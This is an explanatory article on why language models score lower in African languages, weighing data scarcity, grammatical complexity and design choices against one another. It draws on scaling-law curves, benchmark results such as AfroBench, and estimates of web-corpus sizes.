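# Whether language models do worse in African languages because of scarce data or complex grammar

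## The competing explanations and what each predicts

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to predict text. Most work less well in African languages than in English, and less well in some African languages than in others. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) compared results for three models from 2024 and 2025 by world region and found that Africa ranked last, on average, for all three. Researchers disagree about why. A shortage of text is the obvious candidate. According to the same report, African languages make up less than 0.5% of the documents in FineWeb2, a large collection of non-English web text. But many African languages also build words in ways that English does not, and developers have designed most models mainly for English, so the possible causes tend to occur together.

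### How a model learns from text

A model acquires most of its knowledge of a language in pretraining, the first and largest training stage. A tokenizer splits the training text into tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The loss measures the model's average error, and is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain, on average, as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

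No model can bring the loss to zero, because language is not fully predictable. *Scaling Efficient LLMs* (2024) splits the loss into this unpredictability, called the inherent entropy of the language, and the model's excess error. Training reduces only the excess error. More text helps because text is the model's only evidence of how the language is used. A model has much less evidence of what usually surrounds a word if the word appears twice in pretraining than if it appears a thousand times.

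### Eight languages and how they build words

Eight languages come up often in this literature. The table draws on *Natural language processing for African languages* (Adelani, 2025) and includes second-language speakers where figures exist.

| Language | Family and branch | Script | Speakers | Word formation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | Niger-Congo, Bantu | Latin | 71–106 million | Agglutinative, 18 noun classes |
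| Kinyarwanda | Niger-Congo, Bantu | Latin | over 13 million | Agglutinative, 16 noun classes |
| Zulu | Niger-Congo, Bantu | Latin | 28 million | Agglutinative, 17 noun classes |
| Wolof | Niger-Congo, Senegambia | Latin | 12 million | Agglutinative, 10 noun classes |
| Yoruba | Niger-Congo, Volta-Niger | Latin with diacritics | 46 million | Isolating: few prefixes or suffixes |
| Hausa | Afro-Asiatic, Chadic | Latin with extra letters | 77 million | Agglutinative, but few prefixes or suffixes |
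| Amharic | Afro-Asiatic, Semitic | Ge'ez | 57 million | Agglutinative (disputable) |
| Oromo | Afro-Asiatic, Cushitic | Latin | over 37 million | Agglutinative, mostly suffixes |

An agglutinative language builds a word from a string of parts that each carry one meaning. *MasakhaNER* (Adelani, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) includes a Swahili sentence with the verb *alimvisha*, "he dressed him", which combines *a-* for "he", *-li-* for the past, *-m-* for "him", and *-visha* for "dress". A fusional language packs several meanings into one ending, such as the *-o* of Spanish *hablo*, which marks first person, singular and present. Noun classes resemble the genders of French or German, but there are more of them. *MasakhaNER 2.0* (Adelani, Neubig and colleagues, 2022) explains that Zulu nouns for people take *umu-* in the singular and *aba-* in the plural.

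These labels are rough. Adelani's table lists Amharic as agglutinative, but his text notes that Semitic languages often form words by changing what comes between the consonants of a root, which is a different process. None of the eight languages is labeled fusional. Much of the research on whether word formation matters compares agglutinative with fusional languages, so its results apply to a comparison of Zulu with Yoruba only by analogy.

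### Three explanations

The data-scarcity explanation is that models do badly in Wolof because they were trained on little Wolof text. It predicts that they would do as badly in any language with as little text. The intrinsic-difficulty explanation is that something in the language itself makes it harder to learn from a given amount of text. The design explanation is that the problem comes from choices developers made, such as using a tokenizer that breaks Zulu words into arbitrary fragments or making a model fit a hundred languages into one set of parameters.

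Intrinsic difficulty is the oldest of these explanations in language model research, and it usually concerns rich word formation. If one verb has hundreds of forms, each form is rare, and the model has less evidence about each. Cotterell, Mielke and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Are All Languages Equally Hard to Language-Model?*, using translations of the same parliamentary speeches in 21 European languages so that every model had the same content to predict. They compared the total information a model needed to predict a speech with the number of grammatical categories that the language marks by changing its words (6 in English, 198 in Finnish). The rank correlation was 0.59 for their neural network. When they replaced every word with its dictionary form, the correlation disappeared, and Finnish, which had been harder to predict than English, became easier.

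This locates the difference in the word endings, but it does not show that the model learned them badly, because stripping the endings also removes information from the text. Cotterell and colleagues recognized this problem and left open whether inflected sentences carry more content or the models were failing to predict endings that are predictable. A follow-up by the same group, *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?* (Mielke and colleagues, 2019), extended the test to 69 languages and did not reproduce the pattern. In *Morphology Matters*, Park, Steimel and colleagues (2020) found the pattern again in 92 languages, but it was weaker when they split words by linguistically informed methods instead of the usual frequency-based one.

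That last result suggests that the tokenizer is part of the problem. In their survey *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models*, Shani, Reif and colleagues (2026) conclude more generally that gaps between languages "rarely reflect intrinsic modeling complexity". They attribute the gaps to tokenizers and text encodings that produce longer sequences for some languages, sampling and evaluation methods that miscount how much content a model has seen, and interference between dissimilar languages that share parameters. They argue that word formation hurts performance with some tokenizers or training budgets but has little effect with others.

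The survey is probably right that much of the apparent difficulty comes from design, but "rarely" is strong, because better controls mostly shrink the gaps in the studies it reviews without eliminating them. One of its main supports is a finding by Arnett and Bergen (2024), in *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, that the gap between agglutinative and fusional languages lost statistical significance once training text was matched for content. Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025) dispute that inference in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*. Shani and colleagues also concede that the standard datasets may underrepresent the languages with the least text, which include many African languages.

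### One curve or several

A formula makes the disagreement more exact. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, modelled loss as a floor plus one term for the size of the model and another for the amount of training text. For a model so large that its size is no longer the bottleneck, the size term is close to zero, and what remains is a learning curve:

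L(D) = E + B/D^β

- L(D) is the loss after training on D tokens of text.
- E is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited text. It should correspond to the entropy of the language.
- B sets how large the excess loss is at a given amount of text.
- β sets how fast the excess falls as text grows. At β = 0.41, ten times the text divides the excess by about 2.6; at β = 0.26, by about 1.8.

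If scarcity is the only cause, all languages share the same E, B and β and differ only in how much text they have. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) reports fitted values for English of E = 0.67, B of about 3,800 and β = 0.41. On that curve, the loss is 0.70 with 2.8 trillion tokens, the amount of English in the corpus, and 1.54 with 770 million, the amount of Swahili. A language exactly as easy to model as English would therefore show a large gap if it had only as much text as Swahili.

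The intrinsic-difficulty explanation predicts that the loss curves themselves differ between languages, in E, B or β. A higher E means that more text never fully closes the gap, though a higher E may only reflect that a sentence in the language conveys more information. A higher B or a lower β means that the language needs more text to reach the same loss.

Scarcity and difficulty can then act together. An imaginary language with the English curve, but with B 1.5 times as large, would have a loss of about 1.98 with 770 million tokens. Roughly two thirds of its total gap to English would come from having less text and one third from the larger B. To match English at any given loss, it would need 1.5^(1/β) times as much text, or 2.7 times. Yet if both languages had 2.8 trillion tokens, the gap between them would be about 0.015, too small to matter for most purposes. A difference in B therefore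 has little effect among languages with plenty of text and a larger effect where text is scarce. In such a case, the share of the gap due to data has no single value, because the effect of difficulty depends on how much data there is.

Longpre and colleagues fitted six languages separately and describe the curves as nearly parallel, which favours scarcity. I would not read the individual fitted values as properties of the languages, though. Swahili had a β of 0.26 and a floor of 0.00, and a floor of zero would mean that Swahili text is perfectly predictable given enough training. This is probably because the models had to reread the same Swahili text many times, which left few observations on fresh text. Switching from an English-only vocabulary to a multilingual one also moved the fitted β for English from 0.41 to 0.63, a bigger change than the difference between English and Swahili.

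There are still reasons to expect some differences between languages. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts the exponent of the curve from two properties of a text: how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the context grows, and how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with distance. If languages differ in these properties, their curves should differ too. Koplenig and Wolfer (2023), in *Languages with more speakers tend to be harder to (machine-)learn*, trained models on text in 1,293 languages and found that those with more speakers tended to be harder to learn. This counts against explaining the African gap by intrinsic difficulty, since most African languages have far fewer speakers than English.

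Design choices also shift loss curves. Longpre and colleagues found that a multilingual vocabulary raised the amount of computing needed to reach a given loss, even though the language was the same. A difference between two languages' curves can therefore show intrinsic difficulty only if it persists across tokenizers and model designs.

### What children can and cannot show

One argument would rule out intrinsic difficulty on the evidence of human learning alone: children everywhere master the language around them, so no language can be harder than another. In Arnett and Bergen's version, children acquire complex word formation early, especially where the system is regular, and adults master their languages equally well whatever the type. They therefore see no reason in linguistics to expect any language to be harder to learn.

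The evidence on children is patchier than this suggests. *What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?* quotes and criticises a well-known claim of uniformity among children, but that claim covers only children "within a given language". *Consistency and Variability in Children's Word Learning Across Languages* explains that comparing across languages is hard because researchers adapt the standard vocabulary checklists to each language and culture. Grammar can also affect when children learn a word. In *Does Grammatical Structure Accelerate Number Word Learning?*, children whose Slovenian dialect has a special grammatical form for pairs learned the word for "two" sooner than children whose dialect lacks it.

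Even if all children became equally fluent, that would be evidence only about the end of the learning curve. A child with years of experience may be far enough along the curve that a difference in B no longer shows, while a model trained on a small Wolof corpus is not. Children also hear speech in situations that help explain it. Models, as Shani and colleagues point out, start from written text with no knowledge of sounds, words or meanings, so spelling and script affect them from the outset. Learning to read is perhaps the closer comparison. Children learn to read at different rates across languages, although skilled adults read about equally well.

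Zulu has patterns that a learner can pick up from a finite amount of experience, so a model's failure in Zulu cannot mean that the patterns are missing. Current models may still learn these patterns less efficiently than English ones, and *Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation of word-order learnability in language models* (2026) treats this as an open question.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

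The table gives what each explanation predicts if it is the whole story.

| Observation | Scarce data | Intrinsic difficulty | Design choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models of one design train on equal content in each language | The gap closes | The gap remains under every design | The gap remains, but its size varies with the design |
| A model trains on only as much English as there is Swahili | English falls to the Swahili level | English stays ahead | English stays ahead if the design favours it |
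| Developers improve the tokenizer and keep the text the same | Little change | Little change | The gap shrinks |
| Zulu and Yoruba have equal amounts of text | Similar results | Different results under every design | Results depend on the tokenizer |

Comparing Zulu with Yoruba is reasonable because Adelani lists 140 megabytes of each in one large web corpus, although the same number of megabytes may not contain the same amount of content in both languages.

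The table leaves out a common experiment, in which researchers add Hausa text and check whether the model improves at Hausa. All three explanations predict that it will, because models improve with more text in any language. It is more informative to compare Hausa with another language that has the same amount of text. The tokenizer test also has a weakness. A tokenizer may handle Hausa poorly because its builders had little Hausa text, in which case a better tokenizer narrows a gap that scarcity caused.

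The explanations also imply different spending priorities. If scarcity is the only cause, money should go to collecting and digitising text, and the first additions bring the largest gains because the curve is steepest where text is scarce. If a language also has a higher B, collecting text still helps, but the language needs more text than English to reach the same accuracy. If design is the cause, developers can improve accuracy without new text. Shani and colleagues recommend tokenizers that respect word structure, sampling by content instead of by token count, and parameters reserved for particular languages or groups of languages. Such changes may be worth making even where scarcity is the main cause, because Longpre and colleagues saw diminishing returns after training their models on the available Swahili text many times, and Swahili has more text online than most African languages.

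## Measuring how far models fall behind in African languages

Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, to measure how much worse models do in African languages. Typically a team translates an English benchmark into several African languages and compares a model's scores on each version. A low score in Hausa may mean that the model is weak in Hausa, that the translation is bad, or that the scoring program did not recognise a correct answer.

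### The main tests

AfroBench (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2025) is one of the broadest collections of tests and has since been extended to newer models. It covers 15 kinds of task in 64 African languages, but 60% of the languages appear in only a few of its 22 datasets, so the averages for two languages may come from different tests. AfroBench-Lite avoids this problem by using the same seven tests in English and 14 African languages, including all eight described earlier.

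| Test | What the model has to do | Test items per language |
|---|---|---|
| SIB-200 | Name the topic of a sentence | 204 |
| Injongo-Intent | Match a request such as "freeze account" to one of 40 purposes | 640 |
| AfriXNLI | Decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither | 600 |
| Belebele | Answer a four-option question about a short passage | 900 |
| AfriMMLU | Answer four-option knowledge questions in five subjects | 500 |
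| AfriMGSM | Solve a school maths problem stated in words | 250 |
| FLORES-200 | Translate a sentence | 1,012 |

AfriXNLI, AfriMMLU and AfriMGSM make up IrokoBench, a set of human translations of well-known English benchmarks. AfriMMLU, for instance, comes from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a long multiple-choice exam that developers have used for years to compare models. FLORES-200 contains the same sentences in 200 languages. Belebele and SIB-200 also draw on its text, so three of the seven tests depend on the same translations.

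Ojo and colleagues score six of the tests by the percentage of correct answers. They score the translation test from 0 to 100 by how much the model's translation overlaps with a human one, then average all seven scores.

### Scores from 2024 and 2025

The table combines results from Ojo and colleagues with those that Azime and colleagues compiled for newer models. Gemma and Llama are open models, which anyone can download.

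| Model | Year | English | African languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B (Google) | 2024 | 80.6 | 43.5 | 37.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (Meta) | 2024 | 80.0 | 39.9 | 40.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 2024 | 82.6 | 62.8 | 19.8 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 2024 | 85.1 | 66.0 | 19.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 2025 | 79.5 | 52.6 | 26.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | 2025 | 79.7 | 66.5 | 13.2 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 2025 | 81.0 | 67.0 | 14.0 |
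| Llama 4 (Meta) | 2025 | 61.4 | 49.7 | 11.7 |

GPT-4o and Gemma 2 27B were 4.5 points apart in English and 22.5 points apart in the African languages. Both models answered the same questions in the same languages, so how far a model falls behind in the African languages cannot depend only on the languages themselves.

The comparison counts only against the idea that each language carries a constant penalty. It does not rule out intrinsic difficulty, because even a difficult language would fall less far behind in a model that had seen more of it, as the learning curves in the previous section imply. GPT-4o may have trained on more African-language text, and it may also have had more parameters or a more suitable tokenizer. OpenAI has not published enough for outsiders to tell.

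Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 3 27B are the same size, which makes them a cleaner comparison over time. From Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, the average score fell by 1.1 points in English and rose by 9.1 points in African languages. Google changed other things about the model as well, so the cause of the improvement is unclear, but the improvement was mostly in African languages.

The gap between a model's English and African-language scores can mislead when it is reported without the scores themselves. From OpenAI's GPT-4o to GPT-4.1, the gap shrank from 19.1 to 14.0 points, mostly because the English average fell by 4.1. The African average rose by only 1.0. GPT-4.1 scored 73.9 on English reading comprehension, while Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, scored 93.7. GPT-4.1 can certainly read English, so the scoring program probably rejected some of its correct answers because of their form. On the four tests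 where the English score changed by less than three points between the two OpenAI models (topics, intents, AfriXNLI and translation), the gap narrowed by about two points on average.

Progress before that was faster. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) includes results on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, which OpenAI prepared in five African languages with outside researchers and people it calls language facilitators. The scores that OpenAI reports are these:

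| Model | English | Swahili | Hausa | Amharic | Northern Sotho | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 80.3 | 62.1 | 26.1 | 6.1 | 26.9 | 27.3 |
| GPT-4 | 89.7 | 83.5 | 28.8 | 27.4 | 30.0 | 31.7 |
| GPT-4o | 94.8 | 86.5 | 75.4 | 71.4 | 70.0 | 65.8 |

The average gap fell from 51 points with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 21 with GPT-4o. The score in Hausa rose from roughly the level of guessing to 75.4 without any change in Hausa grammar. Some of the early scores may understate the models' ability, though. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 6.1 in Amharic, far below random guessing, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer.

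The gap also depends on the kind of test. For the same African languages, GPT-4o's average score was 6 points below its English score on SIB-200, which tests topic classification, and 31 points below on AfriMGSM, which tests maths. A few familiar words may be enough to identify the topic of a sentence, but the answer to a maths problem can depend on a single word such as "not".

English is also an extreme point of comparison, so it is fairer to compare African languages with those of other regions. In Belebele figures compiled by Azime and colleagues, the best of three models in each region scored 77.0% for Africa, 80.7% for the Americas and Oceania, 81.7% for Southeast Asia and 92.8% for Eastern Europe. Africa still has the lowest score, but it is within five points of all these regions except Eastern Europe.

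Model scores differ among African languages by at least as much as their average score differs from the English score. In *Bridging the Gap*, Alhanai, Kasumovic and colleagues (2024) tested models in 11 of these languages. GPT-4o always did best in Afrikaans, a close relative of Dutch, and worst in Bambara, a Mande language of Mali, and the gap reached 56 points on Belebele. Across the 14 languages in AfroBench-Lite, models did best in Swahili, which has the most web text, and worst in Wolof, which has the least. The ranking of languages depends partly on the model. GPT-4o led in most languages, but Gemini 1.5 Pro beat it in Amharic.

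### Results from newer models

By 2026, the strongest models answered nearly all questions correctly on translated versions of MMLU. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports an average of 94.0% on Global MMLU, which covers 42 languages including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa. Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, averaged 89.0%.

An average over 42 languages is a poor guide to the score in any one of them. Fable 5.1 could have scored only 80% in Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa and still averaged 94.0% overall, if it averaged 95.1% in the other 39 languages. The card gives no scores by language, though Anthropic says in it that output quality varies by language.

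OpenAI tested GPT-5, released in 2025, on professional translations of MMLU into 13 languages. According to Slator's *ChatGPT5 Multilingual Performance*, the version that reasons before answering did slightly better than OpenAI's earlier o3 model in Swahili and Yoruba but slightly worse in several European languages.

Interfaze's *Multilingual Q&A* compares models on MMLU questions in 14 languages. Interfaze sells one of the models and reports that it scored 91.9% in French, 89.8% in Swahili and 83.9% in Yoruba. A company's tests of its own product deserve some caution, but the pattern is plausible. When scores are close to 100%, a small gap in points can mean a large relative difference in errors. Yoruba is only 8 points behind French, but the model makes twice as many errors in it (16.1% against 8.1%). It makes about a quarter more errors in Swahili than in French.

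A model that scores high on multiple-choice exams may still write poorly in Yoruba. Azime and colleagues found that translating from English or French into African languages was notably harder for models than the other tasks in AfroBench-Lite. They expected this, since translation requires a model to produce the language as well as understand it.

### Correcting for guessing

On a four-option test, a model that knows nothing scores about 25%. A simple correction assumes that the model either knows the answer or guesses at random. If it knows a share k of the answers and c is the score from pure guessing, its expected score is

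p = k + (1 − k)c, which gives k = (p − c)/(1 − c).

Gemma 2 27B scored 75.6 on MMLU in English and averaged 40.8 in the African languages, which is 54% of its English score. Random guessing would score about 25, because each question has four options. Corrected for guessing, its scores are (75.6 − 25)/75 = 67% in English and (40.8 − 25)/75 = 21% in the African languages, and the ratio falls to 31%.

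The correction can also change which test appears to show the largest loss. The table below applies it to GPT-4o's average scores from Alhanai and colleagues. In Winogrande, the model chooses which of two people or things a sentence refers to, so guessing would score 50% on average. The three medical tests are sections of MMLU.

| Test | English | 11 African languages | Uncorrected ratio | Corrected ratio |
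|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele | 95.9 | 76.0 | 79% | 72% |
| College medicine | 84.4 | 66.6 | 79% | 70% |
| Clinical knowledge | 89.8 | 70.6 | 79% | 70% |
| Virology | 60.2 | 48.2 | 80% | 66% |
| Winogrande | 83.9 | 64.8 | 77% | 44% |

Before the correction, GPT-4o seems to keep just under 80% of its English ability on every test. After the correction, the loss is much larger on Winogrande than on the other tests, and the share it keeps on virology goes from the highest to the second lowest.

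On Winogrande, where guessing scores 50%, Llama 3 70B averaged 50.6 in the African languages and GPT-3.5 averaged 51.2. Scores this close to chance cannot show whether Zulu is harder for these models than Bambara, because a model with a little ability in one language and none in another may score 50% in both. No correction can fix this. Including languages at chance in a study of what predicts accuracy makes every predictor look weaker than it is. The simplest remedy is to use an easier test or a stronger model. If neither is possible, the study can mark which scores are statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

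The know-or-guess assumption is only approximate. A model that can eliminate two of four options without knowing the answer scores 50%, and the formula converts that score to knowing a third of the answers. The formula also requires every reply to name one of the options.

### Translation errors

If a translator makes a mistake in a FLORES sentence, the translation score falls even when the model translates the original correctly. The same mistake may make a Belebele question unanswerable. SIB-200 should be affected least, since a sentence with one wrong word usually keeps its topic. In a language with poor FLORES translations, every model would therefore tend to score badly on translation and Belebele but relatively well on IrokoBench, which was translated separately.

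Alhanai and colleagues show how much the quality of translations can vary. Freelance translators translated Winogrande into eight African languages, and a second person checked each item. The checkers corrected 4.9% of the items in Sesotho and 65.3% in Shona. These rates do not directly measure how much translation errors lower a model's score, because a correction may fix a spelling or reverse a meaning, and some checkers may have been stricter than others. Two more speakers then rated the corrected translations. At least one judged 5.3% completely wrong, and both judged 0.2% completely wrong.

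Errors at that rate could not produce the gaps reported above. GPT-4o scored 95.9 on Belebele in English and 76.0 in the African languages. If translation errors were the only cause, they would have to spoil 28% of the African-language questions, assuming GPT-4o guessed on each spoiled question, or 21% if it always got those questions wrong. Rates that high are possible for a single badly translated language but seem unlikely as an average over 11.

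Researchers can check a test for translation errors directly by having native speakers review a sample of the questions, then scoring the models again without the faulty ones. A strong model's score provides a rougher check. If a model answers 84% of the questions correctly in Yoruba, translation errors cannot have spoiled much more than a fifth of them, unless the model memorised the answers.

### Content foreign to speakers

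A correctly translated test question can still seem strange to speakers of the new language. One Winogrande item, for example, describes two women who disagree about a song called "Sandstorm" and asks which of them bought a ticket to a jazz concert. According to *LAG-MMLU* (2025), a benchmark for Latvian and the Kenyan language Giriama, MMLU's reliance on US English also limits its use in other languages.

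Alhanai and colleagues asked two speakers of each language whether a typical speaker might find each translated item strange, incoherent or disrespectful. They classed 74.2% of items as culturally appropriate and 20.6% as inappropriate. GPT-4o scored 3.3 points higher on the appropriate ones. Some of the inappropriate items might be harder in any language, so the team also compared GPT-4o's English scores on the same two groups. After they subtracted the English difference, an average gap of 3.0 points remained, ranging from −2.3 in Igbo to +15.6 in Sepedi.

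Inappropriate items make up about a fifth of the usable questions, so removing them would raise the average score in African languages by less than one point. That is small next to the 19-point gap on Winogrande. The effect may be larger in tests about law or history, and it is large in Sepedi, although the average hides this.

Benchmarks built from local exam questions avoid the foreign content of translated tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes one such benchmark, INCLUDE, which takes questions from regional academic and professional exams in 44 languages. But the questions differ from language to language, so a lower score may only mean that one country's exams are harder. Translated tests are more useful for comparing languages because they keep the questions the same.

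### Prompts and answer formats

A prompt is the text that tells the model what to do, and its wording can change the score. For most tests, Ojo and colleagues tried five prompts and reported the best result. This keeps one poorly worded prompt from lowering a model's score, but it also raises scores slightly, especially where they vary most between prompts. The choice of prompt made little difference in translation, but for GPT-4o it made much more in detecting hate speech, solving maths problems, and answering questions from a passage in another language.

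Adding worked examples to the prompt can have a much larger effect. With no examples, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 53.0 on reading comprehension across the African languages in AfroBench. With five examples, it scored 24.4, about the level of guessing. Anyone who saw only the second score would conclude that Gemini could not read these languages. GPT-4o improved slightly with five examples, from 69.1 to 71.9.

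Llama 4 shows the same kind of failure in English. It has the smallest gap of any model in the AfroBench-Lite table, but it scored only 11.2% on MMLU in English and 15.8% in the African languages, well below the 25% expected from guessing. It got 97.6% of the English maths problems right, so it very probably answered the MMLU questions in a form that the scoring program could not read. Such failures shrink the measured gap if they affect English, and widen it if they affect only African languages, as seems to have happened to GPT-3.5 Turbo in Amharic.

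A score below chance is the clearest sign of a format failure, but a format failure can also leave a score above chance. Gemma 2 9B scored 36.3 on intents in English, half the score of the older and smaller Gemma 1.1 7B. Researchers can check for format failures by counting, for each language, the replies that the scoring program could not match to any option, and by reading some of them. They should also publish results for every prompt. If the ranking of two languages changes with the prompt, the difference between their scores is not good evidence about the languages.

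### Small test sets and leaked questions

On a 500-question test, a score of 60% has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points either way. On AfriMGSM, which has 250 problems, the margin is about 6 points. A difference of a few points between Zulu and Xhosa on one test may therefore be due to chance, although an average over 14 languages and seven tests is more stable.

In *Sample-Size Scaling of the African Languages NLI Evaluation*, Tiwari, Ogunremu and colleagues (2026) scored two small models on random samples of 50 to 500 items from AfriXNLI. They recommend at least 300 items per language, which is a sensible minimum but still leaves a margin of error of 5 or 6 percentage points. They also conclude that small samples overstate accuracy, because the Yoruba score fell as the sample grew. That decline was probably chance, since a random sample is as likely to be too easy as too hard.

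Models may also have seen test questions during training. Ojo and colleagues could not determine how much this had happened, because developers disclose too little about their training data. English versions of these benchmarks have circulated for longer and more widely than the African ones, so memorised answers would probably raise English scores more and make the gap look larger than it is. Newly written questions, translated into every language before any model has seen them, would remove the problem.

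### Translation scores

AfroBench scores translations with chrF++, which counts the character sequences and words that a model's translation shares with a human one. Ojo and colleagues acknowledge that such overlap measures sometimes agree poorly with human judgments. They used chrF++ because newer measures, which use another language model to compare meaning, do not cover many African languages.

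The same mistake can lower the score more in one language than in another because their grammars differ. In Zulu, one wrong prefix makes a long word fail to match, whereas in English the same mistake might affect only a short separate word. Counting characters as well as words reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. Accents cause a similar problem. In one AfroBench example, a model had to restore the missing accents in a sentence in Ghomálá', a language of Cameroon. It kept the letters but got many of the accents wrong, and the sentence scored 21.4 out of 100 for character overlap. Accents can change a word's meaning, so some penalty is right, but a reader might still have understood much of the sentence.

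AfroBench-Lite tests translation from English or French. English can't be translated into itself, so the English score on this test must come from some other language pair. Excluding the translation scores changes GPT-4o's gap from 19.1 points to about 18, and Gemma 2 27B's from 37.1 to about 38.

Translation into English allows a better comparison between languages than translation out of it. When models translate FLORES sentences from Zulu, Yoruba and Amharic into English, the scoring program compares every result with the same English text, so differences in spelling and word length between the three languages don't affect the score. However, this tests only how well models understand the languages. To compare how well models write in them, researchers still need native speakers to rate translations into each language.

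## Measuring how much training text a language has

To test the scarcity explanation, researchers need to know how much text in each language a model trained on. Leading companies do not publish this, so most studies rely on a proxy, a related quantity that researchers can measure instead.

Researchers usually estimate how much training text a language has from the amount of text in a public collection of web pages. A company that searches the web for Hausa should find roughly what anyone else finds, so public collections probably rank languages in about the right order. They are less reliable for estimating the actual amount of training text, because a company may also buy books, transcribe broadcasts or have a model write new text.

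### Five proxies

MADLAD-400 (Kudugunta, Caswell and colleagues, 2023) is a collection of web text released by Google researchers. They started from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and ran a language identifier, a program that guesses the language of a text. They then removed pages that looked like junk and dropped 79 of the 498 languages they had searched for. The table compares this collection with four other proxies for the amount of training text.

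| Proxy | What it counts | Figures for African languages | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MADLAD-400 | Characters and documents of web text | 87 of 419 languages are African; 2.4 billion characters of Swahili, 4.5 million of Wolof | Contains nothing newer than August 2022 |
| FineWeb2 | Documents of non-English web text | Under 0.5% of more than 4 billion documents | Documents vary in length |
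| Wikipedia | Articles | 53 of 341 editions, with under 5% of 65 million articles | Covers a single genre |
| Share of a web crawl | Percentage of text in each language | The eight languages described earlier make up 0.03% of the characters in MADLAD-400 | A share is not an amount |
| Speakers | People | From 12 million for Wolof to as many as 106 million for Swahili | Many people write online in another language |

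Ojo and colleagues report that MADLAD-400 contains about 2.4 gigabytes of Swahili text and 5 megabytes of Wolof. These sizes match the character counts because most letters in both languages take up one byte.

FineWeb2 and MADLAD-400 both come from Common Crawl, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources. Azime and colleagues found that Egyptian Arabic has the most Wikipedia articles of any African language, while Moroccan Arabic has the most documents in FineWeb2. They add that their results depend heavily on which language identifier the collection's builders used.

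The number of speakers is a poor guide to how much text a language has. Hausa has about six times as many speakers as Kinyarwanda but less text in MADLAD-400 (630 million characters against 749 million). Across the eight languages, the rank correlation between speakers and text is only 0.5 to 0.6, depending on the estimate of Swahili speakers.

A cruder proxy is whether developers list a language as supported. Hussen, Sewunetie and colleagues (2026) reviewed 20 models in *The State of Large Language Models for African Languages* and identified 41 supported African languages. Only Amharic, Swahili, Afrikaans and Malagasy were consistently supported. But a yes-or-no measure hides large differences, even among these four languages. Swahili has more than four times as much text in MADLAD-400 as Malagasy.

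None of these proxies measures how often a model reads the text. Kudugunta and colleagues balanced the languages in their translation model's training data, but limited the model to reading each language's text at most ten times. With 4.5 million characters of distinct Wolof web text, the model could read up to 45 million characters of Wolof.

### Corpus sizes and the log scale

The table gives the amount of text in MADLAD-400, in millions of characters, before and after the final filters.

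| Language | Before | After | Reduction | Documents left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 15,000,000 | 9,000,000 | 1.7 times | 1.8 billion |
| Swahili | 4,600 | 2,400 | 1.9 times | 537,800 |
| Kinyarwanda | 1,700 | 749 | 2.3 times | 226,500 |
| Hausa | 1,300 | 630 | 2.1 times | 173,500 |
| Amharic | 870 | 509 | 1.7 times | 106,300 |
| Zulu | 1,200 | 257 | 4.7 times | 53,800 |
| Yoruba | 416 | 239 | 1.7 times | 52,100 |
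| Oromo | 1,900 | 89 | 21 times | 18,900 |
| Wolof | 213 | 4.5 | 47 times | 871 |

English has 3,750 times as much text as Swahili, and Swahili has more than 500 times as much as Wolof. If a chart showed English as a bar one kilometre long, Swahili's bar would be 27 centimetres long and Wolof's half a millimetre, so researchers plot the amount of text on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies it by ten. English, Swahili and Wolof are at about 13.0, 9.4 and 6.7 on this scale.

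The learning curve gives a second reason to use a log scale. If the excess loss is B/D^β, doubling the text D divides the excess loss by 2^β (about 1.3 at β = 0.41), whether a language starts with 5 megabytes or 5 gigabytes. Equal distances on a log scale therefore correspond to equal proportional reductions in excess loss.

A twofold error moves a language by 0.3 on this scale, while Swahili and Wolof are 2.7 apart. But Zulu and Yoruba differ by only 8%, so almost any error could reverse their order. Cleaning the text can have a much larger effect. The final filters moved Oromo from second to seventh among the eight languages. Shona went from more than twice as much text as Swahili (10.6 billion characters) to about a ninth as much (266 million).

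### Text in the wrong language

Much of the text the filters removed was probably labelled with the wrong language. Language identifiers mislabel few pages, but even a tiny share of the pages in a common language can outnumber the real pages in a rare one. MADLAD-400 had 3.6 billion documents labelled English before cleaning. If an identifier mistook one English page in a million for Wolof, it would add 3,600 false Wolof documents, four times as many as the cleaned Wolof collection contains.

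The most detailed check of such errors is *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021), for which 51 volunteers read samples of about 100 lines from 205 single-language parts of five public datasets. Fifteen of the samples contained no correct sentences. One supposed sentence of Tswana, a language of Botswana and South Africa, read "TSA PM704".

Two of the five datasets, OSCAR and mC4, contain ordinary web text, while the other three contain translated sentence pairs. The results for OSCAR and mC4 were these:

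| | OSCAR | mC4 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, average per language | 87.2% | 72.4% |
| Wrong language, average per language | 6.3% | 16.0% |
| Not language at all, average per language | 6.5% | 11.4% |
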